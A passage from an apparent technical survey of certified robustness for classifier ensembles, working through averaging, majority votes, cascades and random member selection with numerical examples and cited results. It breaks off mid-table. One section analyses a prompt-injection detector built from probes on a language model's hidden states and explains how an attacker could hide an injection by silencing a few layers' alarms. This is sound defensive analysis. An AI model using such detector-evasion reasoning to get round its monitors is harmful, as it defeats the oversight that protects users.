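| | Class A | Class B | Class C | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Member 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.10 |
| Ensemble | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.45 |

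At x₂ the members swap scores, which leaves the ensemble's scores unchanged. The ensemble's gap is therefore 0.45 at both inputs, below the best member's 0.6. But each member has a gap of 0.6 at one input and 0.1 at the other, so its average is 0.35, below the ensemble's 0.45. The mean of the per-input best is 0.6, so the room above either member's average is 0.25 and the ensemble's shortfall is 0.15. In the algorithm survey's terms, the ensemble closes 40 per cent of the difference between a single member and the per-input best.

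The win comes from the members' different runners-up. Member 1's second-highest score is 0.2, for class B, and member 2's is 0.4, for class C, so they average 0.3. The ensemble's second-highest score is only 0.2, because neither rival has the support of both members. For any averaging ensemble, let tⱼ and sⱼ be member j's highest and second-highest scores at an input, and t_g and s_g the ensemble's. The ensemble's gap exceeds the weighted mean of its members' gaps by

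(Σ aⱼsⱼ − s_g) − (Σ aⱼtⱼ − t_g).

Call this the surplus. In the example it is 0.1 at both inputs.

If the members share a top class, the second bracket is zero and the surplus can't be negative, as the proof of Proposition 5 implies. Under equal smoothness, an ensemble whose members always share a top class therefore averages at least the weighted mean of its members' averages. To beat the best member, its average surplus must exceed that member's lead over the weighted mean. If one member averages 0.6 and the other 0.4, an equal-weight ensemble needs an average surplus above 0.1. If the members have equal averages, as networks trained in the same way roughly do, any positive average surplus is enough.

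When the members have different top classes, the surplus can have either sign. Suppose one member gives the scores 0.5, 0.45 and 0.05, and the other gives 0.1, 0.65 and 0.25. Their gaps are 0.05 and 0.4, with a mean of 0.225. The averaged scores are 0.3, 0.55 and 0.15, so the ensemble's gap is 0.25, above the mean but below the better member's gap. If the members again swap scores at a second, equally likely input, this ensemble too loses to the better member at each input but narrowly beats both members on average.

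An even split has the opposite effect. On the CIFAR-10 image that divided six networks between "horse" and "deer", the surplus was about −0.18, enough to cancel the surplus from nearly two inputs like x₁. The trained ensembles that Petrov and colleagues measured had slightly lower average gaps than a single member. Disagreement about the top class is the likely cause, since nothing else can make the surplus negative.

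### When an average win is impossible

Now suppose that at every input the members agree on both the top class and the runner-up, and that member j has the same Lipschitz constant Lⱼ everywhere. The two classes may change from input to input. Petrov and colleagues give the ensemble's certified radius at one input as

R_g(x) = Σ aⱼ gapⱼ(x) / (2 Σ aⱼLⱼ).

Each member's gap is 2LⱼRⱼ(x). Substituting this gives

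R_g(x) = Σ wⱼRⱼ(x), with wⱼ = aⱼLⱼ / Σ aₖLₖ.

The weights wⱼ are never negative, they sum to 1, and they do not depend on x. Averaging over inputs therefore gives

E[R_g] = Σ wⱼE[Rⱼ] ≤ maxⱼ E[Rⱼ].

For every distribution of inputs, the ensemble's average is a fixed weighted mean of the members' averages, so it can't exceed the largest of them. The same is true of the average certified radius (ACR), because members that always share a top class are correct on the same inputs.

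The proof requires fixed Lipschitz constants. Certificates can instead use a constant that holds only in a region around x, and then the weights wⱼ may change with the input. Suppose that at x₁ member 1 has a gap of 0.8 and a local constant of 0.4, for a radius of 1, while member 2 has a gap of 0.04 and a local constant of 0.1, for a radius of 0.2. The equal-weight ensemble has a gap of 0.42 and a constant of 0.25, for a radius of 0.84. If the members swap these values at x₂, each member's radius averages 0.6 over the two inputs and the ensemble's averages 0.84, although all three classifiers have the same top two classes. The ensemble wins on average because its radius gives more weight to the member with the larger local constant, which in this example is the more robust member at each input.

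An ensemble cannot win on average with only two classes and fixed Lipschitz constants, even when its members disagree, which is why the worked example needs a third class. Let mⱼ(x) be member j's score for class 1 minus its score for class 2, so that its gap is |mⱼ(x)|. The ensemble's gap is |Σ aⱼmⱼ(x)|, which never exceeds Σ aⱼ|mⱼ(x)|. So the ensemble's radius is at most the same fixed weighted mean as before, and strictly less at inputs where the members disagree.

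A similar limit applies to randomized smoothing with the two-class radius formula, σΦ⁻¹(pA), when the ensemble averages the class probabilities of members smoothed with the same σ. Above one half, Φ⁻¹ rises at an increasing rate, so the radius at an average probability is at most the average of the radii. This still holds when the radius is set to zero for probabilities below one half. So at every input, the ensemble's radius is at most the weighted mean of its members' radii, whether or not they agree, and the same is true when wrong predictions count as zero. Under this formula, no such ensemble can have a higher ACR than its best member.

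The worked example shows how much the choice of formula matters. Read its scores as class probabilities under noise:

| Radius formula | Each member's average | Ensemble's average |
|---|---|---|
| Two-class form, using pA only | 0.42σ | 0.39σ |
| General form, using pA and pB | 0.48σ | 0.61σ |

Both rows use the same classifiers and predictions. The two-class form doesn't use the runner-up's probability, the only quantity that averaging improved. This limit doesn't apply to ensembles that average their members first and then smooth the result, because their share of votes under noise isn't the average of the members' shares.

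### The parallel with averaging numerical predictions

People who average numerical predictions have known a similar effect for decades. In their survey of ensemble methods, Brown, Wyatt and colleagues (2004), in *Diversity Creation Methods*, go through a result by Krogh and Vedelsby. If members predict fⱼ, their weighted average is f̄ and the correct value is d, then at any single input

(f̄ − d)² = Σ aⱼ(fⱼ − d)² − Σ aⱼ(fⱼ − f̄)².

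The last term measures how far the members spread around their average. It can't be negative, so the ensemble's squared error is at most the weighted mean of the members' squared errors. Some member may still beat the ensemble at a given input, as Brown and colleagues point out. But without a way to identify that member, one could only pick at random, and over many inputs averaging does better than a random pick.

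Suppose the correct value is 0 at two inputs. One member predicts 0 and then 2, and the other predicts 2 and then 0, so the ensemble predicts 1 both times. At each input, the ensemble's squared error is 1 and the better member's is 0. Averaged over both inputs, however, the ensemble's squared error is 1 and each member's is 2. The mean absolute error is 1 for the ensemble and for both members. The ensemble's advantage comes from squaring, which penalises one large error more than two moderate ones. Gaps between the same two classes behave like the absolute errors here, so averaging them gives the ensemble no advantage.

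Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023) warn in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* that people often wrongly cite the Krogh–Vedelsby result as the reason all ensembles work. The formula applies only to squared error and an arithmetic mean, so it proves nothing about certified radii.

Classifiers do have a comparable guarantee if margins are signed. A signed margin is the correct class's score minus the highest other score, so it is negative when the prediction is wrong. The correct class's lead over each other class in the ensemble is the weighted mean of its leads over that class in the members, and each member's lead is at least that member's margin. The ensemble's margin is therefore at least the weighted mean of the members' margins at every input, even when the members disagree.

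Measures that treat errors more leniently lose this guarantee. Suppose class A is correct, and one member scores classes A, B and C at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, while the other scores them at 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The members' margins are 0.3 and −0.3, which average to 0, and the ensemble's margin is also 0. If a wrong prediction counts as zero, the members' mean rises to 0.15. If it counts as the absolute value of its margin, the mean rises to 0.3. The ensemble stays at 0 in both cases, so its apparent loss comes entirely from how the measure scores the wrong member.

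### Equal means and different thresholds

Members that share their top two classes can't lose to the ensemble on mean radius, but they can lose on other measures. Suppose two members always agree on the top two classes, every prediction is correct, L = 0.5 for all scores, and the gaps at two equally likely inputs are as follows:

| | x₁ | x₂ | Mean | Certified accuracy at 0.4 | Certified accuracy at 0.6 |
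|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| Member 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| Ensemble | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 100% | 0% |

All three means are equal, but a study that reports certified accuracy at a radius of 0.4 would find the ensemble twice as good as either member, while one that reports it at 0.6 would find the ensemble useless. Averaging has moved robustness from the inputs where each member had plenty to the inputs where it had little. This raises certified accuracy when the average radius meets the threshold and lowers it when only an unusually large radius does.

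The choice of threshold is often hard to justify. *RoBIC* (2021), a benchmark for robustness against attacks, criticises reporting an attacker's success at one arbitrary distortion, and gives as an example RobustBench, a widely used benchmark that reports its score at a distortion of 0.5. *RoBIC* instead describes an attack by the whole curve of success against distortion. For the members in the table, the curves would show that the ensemble is better at every threshold between 0.1 and 0.5 and worse at every threshold between 0.5 and 0.9.

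Some measures favour the ensemble even when the researcher doesn't choose a threshold. If changes larger than 0.4 don't matter because people would notice them, one might cap each radius at 0.4 before averaging. Each member then averages 0.25 and the ensemble averages 0.4. Robustness beyond the cap adds nothing to the average, so spreading the same total robustness evenly across inputs can raise the average but never lower it.

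### How common each input is

An average also depends on how often each input occurs. In the three-class example, each member's gap is 0.6 at one input and 0.1 at the other. If x₁ occurs with probability p, member 1's average gap is 0.1 + 0.5p, while the ensemble's is 0.45 for every p.

| Probability of x₁ | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
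| Member 2 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Ensemble | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

With the same classifiers, member 1 does better on average than the ensemble when x₁ has a probability above 0.7, and member 2 does better when that probability is below 0.3. As one input comes to dominate, it largely determines the average, so it becomes harder for the ensemble to beat the member that is best there.

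Adjusting the members' weights helps a little. With weights of 0.6 for member 1 and 0.4 for member 2, the ensemble's gaps are 0.52 at x₁ and 0.38 at x₂, both still below the best member's gap at that input. The ensemble's average exceeds member 1's until p reaches 7/9, or about 0.78. Above that, no weighting of the two members gives a higher average than member 1 alone.

This makes the composition of a test set important. Giraudon and colleagues distrust the mean radius for this reason and propose giving less weight to easy inputs, which they identify by a low loss of the kind used in training. But each classifier's weights would depend on its own loss, so x₁ would count for less in member 1's score than in member 2's. Their correction suits classifiers for which the same inputs are difficult, and the ensemble here can win on average only because different inputs are difficult for different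 members.

A measured case shows the same dependence for numerical errors. *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains* (2024) averaged three networks trained to do arithmetic and tested them on 5,000 inputs of the familiar kind and 5,000 of an unfamiliar kind. The errors on familiar inputs are multiplied by 100:

| | Mean error, familiar | Largest error, familiar | Mean error, unfamiliar | Largest error, unfamiliar |
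|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 5.60 | 37.44 | 9.23 | 69.70 |
| Network 2 | 3.84 | 45.33 | 5.61 | 56.90 |
| Network 3 | 2.98 | 37.01 | 6.77 | 84.81 |
| Ensemble | 2.65 | 23.28 | 5.67 | 35.59 |

The ensemble had the lowest mean error on familiar inputs, where network 3 was the best single network. On unfamiliar inputs, network 2 had a slightly lower mean error than the ensemble. The ensemble's largest error was well below every network's on both kinds of input, so its advantage in the worst case was much steadier than its advantage in the mean. These are errors in numerical predictions rather than certified radii.

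### Attackers who choose the input

In the three-class example, the ensemble's smallest gap is 0.45 and each member's is 0.1, whatever the value of p. Whether the smallest gap matters more than the average depends on who chooses the inputs. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer et al., 2018) distinguishes attackers who must alter an input drawn from the data from those who may choose their own starting point. Someone streaming a particular boxing match past a copyright filter has to start from that match. A spammer may need to get a specific message through a filter, or may accept any message that gets through.

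Adversarial risk, which *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) also uses, is an average over inputs, so it describes an attacker who can't choose which input to attack. The average is irrelevant if the attacker can choose any input. Even attackers with a limited number of attempts should start with the inputs that are easiest to attack, as *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (2019) recommends.

Suppose the certificates in the example equal the true radii and the attacker can change an input by up to 0.5. An attacker who receives x₁ or x₂ at random succeeds half the time against member 1 and every time against the ensemble. An attacker who can choose the input always succeeds against both, using x₂ against member 1. If the limit is 0.3, the attacker who can choose still always succeeds against member 1 but never against the ensemble. Against this attacker, the ensemble is at least as good as either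 member at every limit.

The better choice also depends on who moves first. If the defender knows that 90 per cent of inputs will always resemble x₁, member 1 is the better choice on average. Gilmer and colleagues point out that any attack procedure that ignores the defender's model amounts to a fixed distribution of inputs, to which a defender can adapt. Research on defences usually assumes instead that the defender commits to a model and the attacker then studies it. An attacker who knows that member 1 is in use will send x₂, however rare it was before.

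Average robustness can reveal little about selected inputs. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, argue that a figure such as "90% robust accuracy" doesn't describe the samples that are easiest to attack. They took CIFAR-10 training images that lay close to a class boundary, replaced each label with the runner-up class and trained a network to resist attacks. They then searched for small changes that would restore the original label. Attacks of the same maximum size succeeded on 36.8 per cent of ordinary images and 91.1 per cent of the planted ones. The second figure is an upper extreme, because an outside attacker couldn't normally plant mislabelled images in the training data.

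Ensembles protect against such selection only where their members agree. If the members are equally smooth and agree on the top class at every input, the ensemble's smallest gap is at least the weighted mean of the members' smallest gaps. It is usually larger when the members are weak at different inputs, as in the example.

Disagreement between the members removes this protection. For example, a third input, x₃, might occur with a probability of 1 per cent, with one member scoring the three classes 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the other scoring them 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. Each member has a gap of 0.3 there and the ensemble has none. If the remaining probability is split evenly between x₁ and x₂, the ensemble still has the larger average gap, 0.446 against 0.350 for each member. But its smallest gap is now 0, against 0.1 for each member, and an attacker who can choose the input will submit x₃. At least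 one member is wrong about x₃, so a measure that counts errors as zero gives that member a worst case as bad as the ensemble's. A member that is right about x₃ keeps its smallest gap of 0.1.

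## Voting, choosing a member per input, and choosing at random

Instead of averaging its members' scores, an ensemble can let them vote, answer with whichever member is most robust at the input, or draw a member at random. An averaging ensemble can be more robust on average than every member, yet less robust at each input than the best member for that input. In general, the other three methods don't avoid this shortfall either, though they fail in different ways.

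### Majority votes

Suppose three members label an image "horse" with certified radii of 1, 0.8 and 0. A perturbation smaller than 0.8 can change the label of only one member, so "horse" keeps two of the three votes. The majority vote is therefore robust to at least a radius of 0.8, the median of the three. The same argument gives the median radius for any odd number of members that agree.

If these radii rotate among the members over three equally likely inputs, the vote has a certified radius of 0.8 at every input, while each member averages 0.6. The vote therefore has a larger average radius than any member, even though the best member at each input has a radius of 1. This can happen with just two classes, whereas an averaging ensemble with two classes and fixed Lipschitz constants can never have a larger average radius than all of its members.

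A vote can also do much worse than its members. In the lower row of this table, each member has a certificate at only one of the three inputs. The averaging ensemble's members are equally smooth and agree on the top two classes.

| Radii at each input, rotating among the members | Each member's mean | Best member per input | Averaging ensemble | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.8, 0 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
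| 1, 0, 0 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 0 |

The averaging ensemble's radius depends on all three members' radii, while the voting ensemble's radius depends only on the middle one. Voting therefore helps on inputs where two members are robust and hurts where only one is.

Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers*, prove a more general result, which allows for unequal weights and for members that disagree. They fix a radius ε and ask each member for a class and for whether it has a certificate at that radius. The vote has a certificate if

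certified weight for the winner > uncertified weight + certified weight for any rival.

With five equal members, three might have certificates for "horse" and one for "deer", while the fifth has none. The vote for "horse" is secure because 3 is more than 1 + 1. Members with certificates can't change their votes within ε, so at worst an attacker can move every uncertified vote to the strongest rival. If the members' certificates are sound, the vote's certificate is sound too, meaning that it never overstates the vote's robustness. It may understate that robustness, because it counts an uncertified member against the winner even if no change within ε would alter that member's vote.

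Mangal and colleagues also give an example in which voting raises certified accuracy from 50 to 75 per cent. Each of three members is correct, with a certificate, on 50 of 100 images:

- Member A on images 1 to 50
- Member B on images 26 to 75
- Member C on images 1 to 25 and 51 to 75

Two members have certificates on each of the first 75 images, so the vote has one there too. No other arrangement could do better, because the members have 150 certificates between them and the vote needs two for each image. The worst arrangement puts all three members' certificates on the same 25 images and one certificate on each of the other 75, so the vote has certificates on only 25 per cent of the images.

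Mangal and colleagues found that voting among trained networks gave lower certified accuracy than the best member. They used networks that an earlier project had trained in sequence, each on the images that the previous networks had failed to certify. On MNIST, with changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, the best network in one group had a certified accuracy of 95.54 per cent, while an equally weighted vote had 0.01 per cent. Because they were trained in sequence, the networks had certificates on almost entirely separate images, as in the lower row of the table.

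They then trained three networks on all the data, differing only in the randomness of training. An equal vote still had lower certified accuracy than the best network in all eight settings. The gap was often small, as in one MNIST setting (95.56 against 95.61 per cent), but in the worst CIFAR-10 setting the vote reached only 37.07 per cent against 46.05. The networks succeeded on mostly the same images, so voting could gain few extra ones. Mangal and colleagues also tried learning the weights from data. For the networks trained in sequence, nearly all the weight usually went to a single network, so the vote was effectively that network's prediction alone.

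### Is the middle radius exact?

The vote's true radius can be larger than the middle one, because an attacker needs a single change that fools two members at once. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) use the same kind of argument in *Beyond Over-Refusal* for a detector of prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in text that a language model will read, such as a web page. Each member of the detector is a linear test on the hidden state of one of the model's layers, which is the list of numbers that the layer computes. The detector flags a text if at least Γ of these tests are positive.

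For a safe text, each layer's margin is the distance from its hidden state to the nearest point where that layer would flag the text. A false alarm requires Γ layers to flag the text, so a disturbance smaller than the Γ-th smallest margin cannot cause one. With three layers and Γ = 2, this bound is again the middle margin.

This value is only a lower bound on the ensemble's radius in Chen and colleagues' set-up, where the attacker adds one vector to the hidden states, although they state that it is exact. Suppose there are two layers, each with a margin of 1, and Γ = 2. The formula gives a radius of 1. But the shortest vector that sets off both layers has length √2, about 1.41, if they respond to perpendicular directions, and no such vector exists if they respond to opposite directions. The formula would be exact if the attacker could disturb each layer separately, or if all the layers responded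 to the same direction. Chen and colleagues also write that the difficulty of finding one vector for several layers makes the effective radius larger, which is consistent with a lower bound.

Their guarantee covers false alarms on safe texts, not missed attacks. To hide an injection, an attacker has to silence alarms. If five of seven layers raise an alarm and the detector needs four, silencing two is enough, so the corresponding bound is the second-smallest margin among those five. The margins are also distances between hidden states, which someone who can only edit a web page doesn't control directly.

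### Votes over separate parts of the training data

Voting can also protect against tampering with training labels. The ensembles in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* train each member on a separate part of the data, so one flipped label affects only one member. If the winning class has 700 of 1,200 votes and the runner-up has 300, an attacker must switch 200 members' votes to the runner-up to produce a tie. The certified number of flipped labels is half the difference in votes, adjusted for how the ensemble breaks ties.

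This count assumes that a single flipped label can change a member's vote, so with 10 members it could never certify more than five flips. The 2026 study instead calculates how many flips it takes to change each member's vote, then finds the fewest flips that would change the ensemble's result. Under this certificate, an ensemble with 10 members withstood 219 flips for half of the correctly classified CIFAR-10 images, and one with 1,000 members withstood 173.

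A single model trained on all the data could have a large advantage over an ensemble. In telling handwritten 1s from 7s, the single model still had a certified accuracy of nearly 80 per cent at a number of flips where the best ensemble tested, with 10 parts, had a certified accuracy of zero.

One reason may be that an attacker can ignore half the members of a voting ensemble. Suppose a single model adds up equal contributions from 1,000 labels, of which 700 favour the right class and 300 the wrong one. An attacker must flip 200 labels to produce a tie. If the labels are instead split evenly among ten voting members, each has 70 labels for the right class and 30 for the wrong one, and flipping 20 brings that member to a tie. The attacker needs to do this to only five members, which takes 100 flips, much as a party can win most districts with a minority of the votes.

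Most of these results concern idealised, infinitely wide networks with strong regularisation, a training penalty that limits how closely a model follows individual examples. With weak regularisation, using more parts made the ensembles more robust. The comparison also can't show whether the vote was less robust than its best member, because each member was trained on less data than the single model.

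### Answering with the most robust member

So far, the per-input best has served only as a basis for comparison. An ensemble could try to achieve it by computing every member's certificate at the input and answering with the member whose certified radius is largest. That radius may not hold for the ensemble, because the ensemble selects again after a perturbation and may select a different member. The certificate proves only that the original member's prediction stays the same within the radius.

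Cascades have this flaw. A cascade checks its members in a fixed order and returns the prediction of the first one with a certificate at radius ε. If none has a certificate, it returns the last member's prediction. Earlier work treated the certificate of the selected member as a certificate for the whole cascade, and Mangal and colleagues prove with a counterexample that this is unsound.

To illustrate their counterexample with numbers, let the inputs be points on a line and let ε = 1. Member A predicts "horse" below −0.5 and "deer" above it. Member B predicts "horse" below 1.2 and "deer" above it. The cascade checks A before B.

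| | Distance to A's boundary | Distance to B's boundary | Member that answers | Cascade's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 0.5 (no certificate) | 1.2 (certificate) | B | horse |
| x = 0.8 | 1.3 (certificate) | 0.4 (no certificate) | A | deer |

At x = 0, the cascade returns "horse" with a certificate for changes of up to 1, but a change of 0.8 turns the prediction into "deer". The prediction switches at 0.5, where A first has a certificate, so the true radius is half the certified one. Both members' certificates are correct. B still predicts "horse" at 0.8, and A predicts "deer" at both points but has no certificate at 0.

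Mangal and colleagues used this weakness to attack the cascades of the earlier project. Their attack searches near an image for a point where the cascade uses a different member that predicts another class, or where none of the earlier members can certify its prediction and the last one is wrong. One MNIST cascade of six networks had a supposed certified accuracy of 96.3 per cent. The attack succeeded on 88.7 per cent of the images counted in that figure, and accuracy under attack was 11.2 per cent. The best single network in the cascade had a sound certified accuracy of 95.5 per cent. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded on 2.7 to 17.7 per cent of the supposedly certified images.

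They conclude that a cascade is almost always less robust than its best member, but their measurements show this in only seven of 15 settings, all seven on MNIST. In the other eight, the cascade's accuracy under attack was higher than the best network's certified accuracy, for example 58.2 against 52.7 per cent in one CIFAR-10 setting. This doesn't prove that those cascades were better, because an attack can miss input changes that would have caused errors. On another MNIST cascade, a slower version of the attack lowered the measured accuracy from 7.7 to 4.9 per cent.

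Choosing the largest radius instead of the first certificate doesn't fix the problem. In the example, B has the larger radius at 0 and A has the larger radius beyond 0.35, so the prediction changes at 0.35, which is within B's radius of 1.2 at 0. An equal-weight average of the two members would change its prediction at the same point if each member's score gap ("deer" minus "horse") equalled its signed distance from its boundary. When two numbers have opposite signs, their sum has the sign of the one with the larger absolute value. With two classes and two equally smooth members, picking the member with the larger gap therefore gives the same predictions as averaging their scores.

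A selector of this kind can have a sound certificate, but a smaller one than the member it selects. Let two members agree at x, with certified radii R and r, where R is larger. After a change of length d, the stronger member still has a radius of at least R − d, because neither of the usual radius formulas lets a radius shrink faster than the input moves. If the weaker member now predicts another class, its new radius is at most d − r, since its old and new safe regions can't overlap. It can take over only when d − r is at least R − d, so the selector's prediction holds for all changes smaller than

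(R + r) / 2.

In the earlier three-class example, the members' radii were 0.6 and 0.1 at each input. The selector's guaranteed radius is 0.35, the same as each member's average radius and less than the averaging ensemble's 0.45. If the members disagree at x, the guaranteed radius falls to (R − r)/2.

The largest of several certificates for a single classifier remains valid, because the same classifier answers at x and at every point nearby.

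### Drawing a member at random

A randomized ensemble draws one member for each query and runs only that member, which saves computing. The attacker may know the members and their probabilities, but must choose a change to the input before the draw. The ensemble's risk at a given input is the highest probability of a wrong answer that any allowed change can produce. Its adversarial risk η is the average of this risk over all inputs.

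Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, prove limits on this risk. Number the M members so that their own adversarial risks rise from η₁ to η_M. Then for any drawing probabilities,

minₖ (ηₖ / k) ≤ η ≤ η_M.

The upper limit holds because an attacker who must choose one change for all members can't do better than one who could tailor a change to each. The ensemble's risk is therefore at most the weighted mean of its members' risks, which can't exceed the largest of them. An ensemble that averages scores can exceed this limit. In an example by Dbouk and Shanbhag, each of two linear classifiers is wrong on one of two points, and their average is wrong on both even without an attack.

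The lower limit is easiest to understand when the ensemble draws equally among its k most robust members. The attacker can fool member k on a share ηₖ of the inputs, and that member answers with probability 1/k, so the ensemble's risk is at least ηₖ/k. If three members have risks of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, the ratios ηₖ/k are 0.4, 0.25 and 0.3, and no drawing probabilities can bring the ensemble's risk below the smallest ratio, 0.25.

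Choosing a member at random can also be more robust on average than any single member, even when at each input some member is more robust than the random choice. For example, an ensemble might have three members and face three equally likely inputs, with a different member safe at each input. The other two members are vulnerable at that input, but no single change fools both.

| Adversarial risk | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Average |
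|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Member B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Member C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Equal random choice | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Any change fools at most one of the three members, so the ensemble's risk is 1/3 at every input. This is higher than the safe member's risk of 0 at each input, but half of every member's average risk.

The lower limit in this case is 2/9. The ensemble would reach it if all three members were vulnerable on the same two thirds of the inputs, but still to different changes. On those inputs, each member would have a risk of 1 and the ensemble a risk of 1/3. Random choice therefore works better with members that are vulnerable to different changes on the same inputs than with members that are vulnerable on different inputs.

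With only two members, random choice can't win on average without also beating both members at some input. Let P be the share of inputs where both members are vulnerable but no single change fools both. Dbouk and Shanbhag show that an equal draw has the risk

(η₁ + η₂ − P) / 2,

which is lower than both members' risks exactly when P exceeds the difference between them. If the members' risks are 0.4 and 0.5 and P is 0.2, the ensemble's risk is 0.35. On all the inputs outside P, the ensemble's risk is just the mean of the members' risks. Its whole advantage comes from inputs where it beats both.

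All these risks are for a single attempt. In the three-member example, an attacker who submits the same altered input five times, with a fresh draw each time, has an 87 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

### Replacing the random choice with a fixed rule

A majority vote would have no risk in the three-member example. No change fools two members, so the correct class always keeps at least two votes. The vote's certificate would not show this, because only one member has a certificate at each input.

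*On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco-Heredia et al., 2023) proves that for any randomized classifier with two classes, there is a deterministic one whose adversarial risk is at least as low. One way to see why is to let p(x) be the probability that the randomized classifier answers "horse" at x, and to consider deterministic classifiers that answer "horse" whenever p(x) exceeds a threshold t between 0 and 1. If an image shows a horse and the attacker can lower p(x) no further than 0.7, the randomized classifier's risk there is 0.3, and the thresholds that fail are those from 0.7 to 1, which are 30 per cent of all thresholds. The share of thresholds that fail equals the randomized classifier's risk at every input, so the average risk over all thresholds equals the randomized classifier's overall risk. At least one threshold must have a risk no higher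 than that average.

For a randomized ensemble, such a deterministic classifier is a weighted vote in which "horse" must receive more than a fraction t of the vote. Voting requires running every member on every input, so choosing one member at random may still be preferable when computing power is limited.

Early experiments made random choice look better than it was. In 2020, Pinot and colleagues proposed a defence that draws from two networks. Two groups, including Dbouk and Shanbhag in earlier work, later broke it independently with stronger attacks. The defence was weak because its second network had an adversarial risk of 1. Given the limits on risk, drawing from the two networks couldn't bring the risk below one half unless the first network's risk was already below one half. Pinot and colleagues also reported that drawing the networks with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 was the single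 best choice. That can't be right, because with two members, an equal draw or one member alone is always at least as good as any other choice.

The measured accuracy of a random draw depends on the strength of the attack. Dbouk and Shanbhag tested a random draw from five CIFAR-10 networks, each trained to resist attacks. It classified 49.3 per cent of images correctly under a common attack adapted to random draws, but only 45.8 per cent under their own strongest attack. That was still nearly four points better than the individual networks, which scored about 42 per cent. Training the members for random choice raised the result to 47.4 per cent. With four larger networks, their method reached 52.1 per cent, about the same as an ensemble that averages its members' scores, while using a quarter of the computation per image.

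### Whether members fail together

The gain from voting or random choice depends on how often one change fools several members. Suppose each of three members is wrong on 20 per cent of attacked inputs. The majority vote's error rate could then be any of these:

| How the members' errors are related | Vote's error rate |
|---|---|
| No two members are ever wrong together | 0% |
| Errors are independent | 10.4% |
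| All three are always wrong together | 20% |
| Errors always come in pairs | 30% |

In the last case the vote is worse than every member. An attacker also searches for changes that make members err together, so even if their errors were independent under ordinary conditions, they could still coincide under attack.

Independence can matter even without an attacker, as in Chen and colleagues' detector. If each of seven layers raises a false alarm on 10 per cent of safe texts and the detector needs four alarms, Chen and colleagues' formula gives a false-alarm rate of at most 4.5 per cent, assuming the layers are independent. If all the layers were wrong on the same texts, the rate would be 10 per cent. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the layers may not be independent and that their limit is then too optimistic.

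Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, make a related case for diversity. A Rashomon set contains all the models of some type whose performance is close to the best. They give a theorem that an ensemble of sufficiently diverse models from such a set can be more robust, because a perturbation is then less likely to affect all of them. The requirement of sufficient diversity matters because independent errors are hard to achieve among good models. Two models that are each wrong on 5 per cent of ordinary inputs can disagree on at most 10 per cent of them, because at least one is wrong wherever they differ.

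Disagreement on attacked inputs matters more and can be larger. Hsu and colleagues show that when an attack targets one model, the difference between its error rate and another model's on the attacked inputs is at most the share of those inputs on which the two models disagree. In their experiments with small decision trees, the trees that differed most from the target on ordinary data also tended to classify the attacked inputs best. Because those attacks targeted a single tree, the results are stronger evidence for switching to another tree after noticing an attack than for using an ensemble when the attacker knows every member.

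Dbouk and Shanbhag measured the risk from such an attacker using five networks that differed only in their random starting points. The networks' adversarial risks averaged 57.9 per cent. If all five had been vulnerable on the same images but never to the same change, choosing among them at random with equal probability could have lowered the risk to about 11.6 per cent. The measured risk was 54.2 per cent, so random choice achieved only about 8 per cent of the possible reduction. In most cases, a change that fooled one of these networks could fool the others.

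## Input-by-input comparisons on trained classifiers

The theorems establish which cases are possible at a single input, but not how often each one occurs. Finding that out requires comparing the ensemble with every member at the same inputs. Petrov and colleagues did this for 1,000 ensembles of random scores and four ensembles of trained image classifiers, comparing prediction gaps throughout. In the trained ensembles, all members are equally smooth, so the classifier with the larger gap at an input also has the larger certified radius there.

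### Random scores

In the simulation, Petrov and colleagues drew each member's four class scores uniformly at random from all lists of four non-negative numbers that add up to 1. Of the equal-weight ensembles, 43.2 per cent were less robust than their worst member, and only a handful were more robust than their best.

Such members have small gaps, 0.25 on average. Two of them share a top class a quarter of the time, three of them one time in 16, and four of them one time in 64. If the three ensemble sizes were equally common, all members shared a top class in only about 11 per cent of the ensembles. All the losses were among the other 89 per cent or so, and nearly half of those ensembles were losses.

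### Four trained ensembles

Petrov and colleagues built four ensembles from trained networks that Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021) had released with *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*. Three ensembles have six ResNet20s each and classify CIFAR-10 images, with one ensemble for each of three noise levels. The fourth has three ResNet50s and classifies ImageNet images. A ResNet20 is a small image network with about 270,000 adjustable weights, while a ResNet50 has about 26 million. Members of the same ensemble differ only in their random seed, which determines the random choices made during training.

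Petrov and colleagues smoothed each member separately, using the noise level σ it was trained with, and then averaged the smoothed scores with equal weights. Horváth and colleagues instead average first and then smooth, and they report that ensembles are more robust. Petrov and colleagues evaluated the three CIFAR-10 ensembles on the same 1,000 test images and the ImageNet ensemble on 500. They also plotted each ensemble against one of its members and omitted the plots for the other members because they were similar.

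| | CIFAR-10, σ = 0.25 | CIFAR-10, σ = 0.5 | CIFAR-10, σ = 1.0 | ImageNet, σ = 1.0 |
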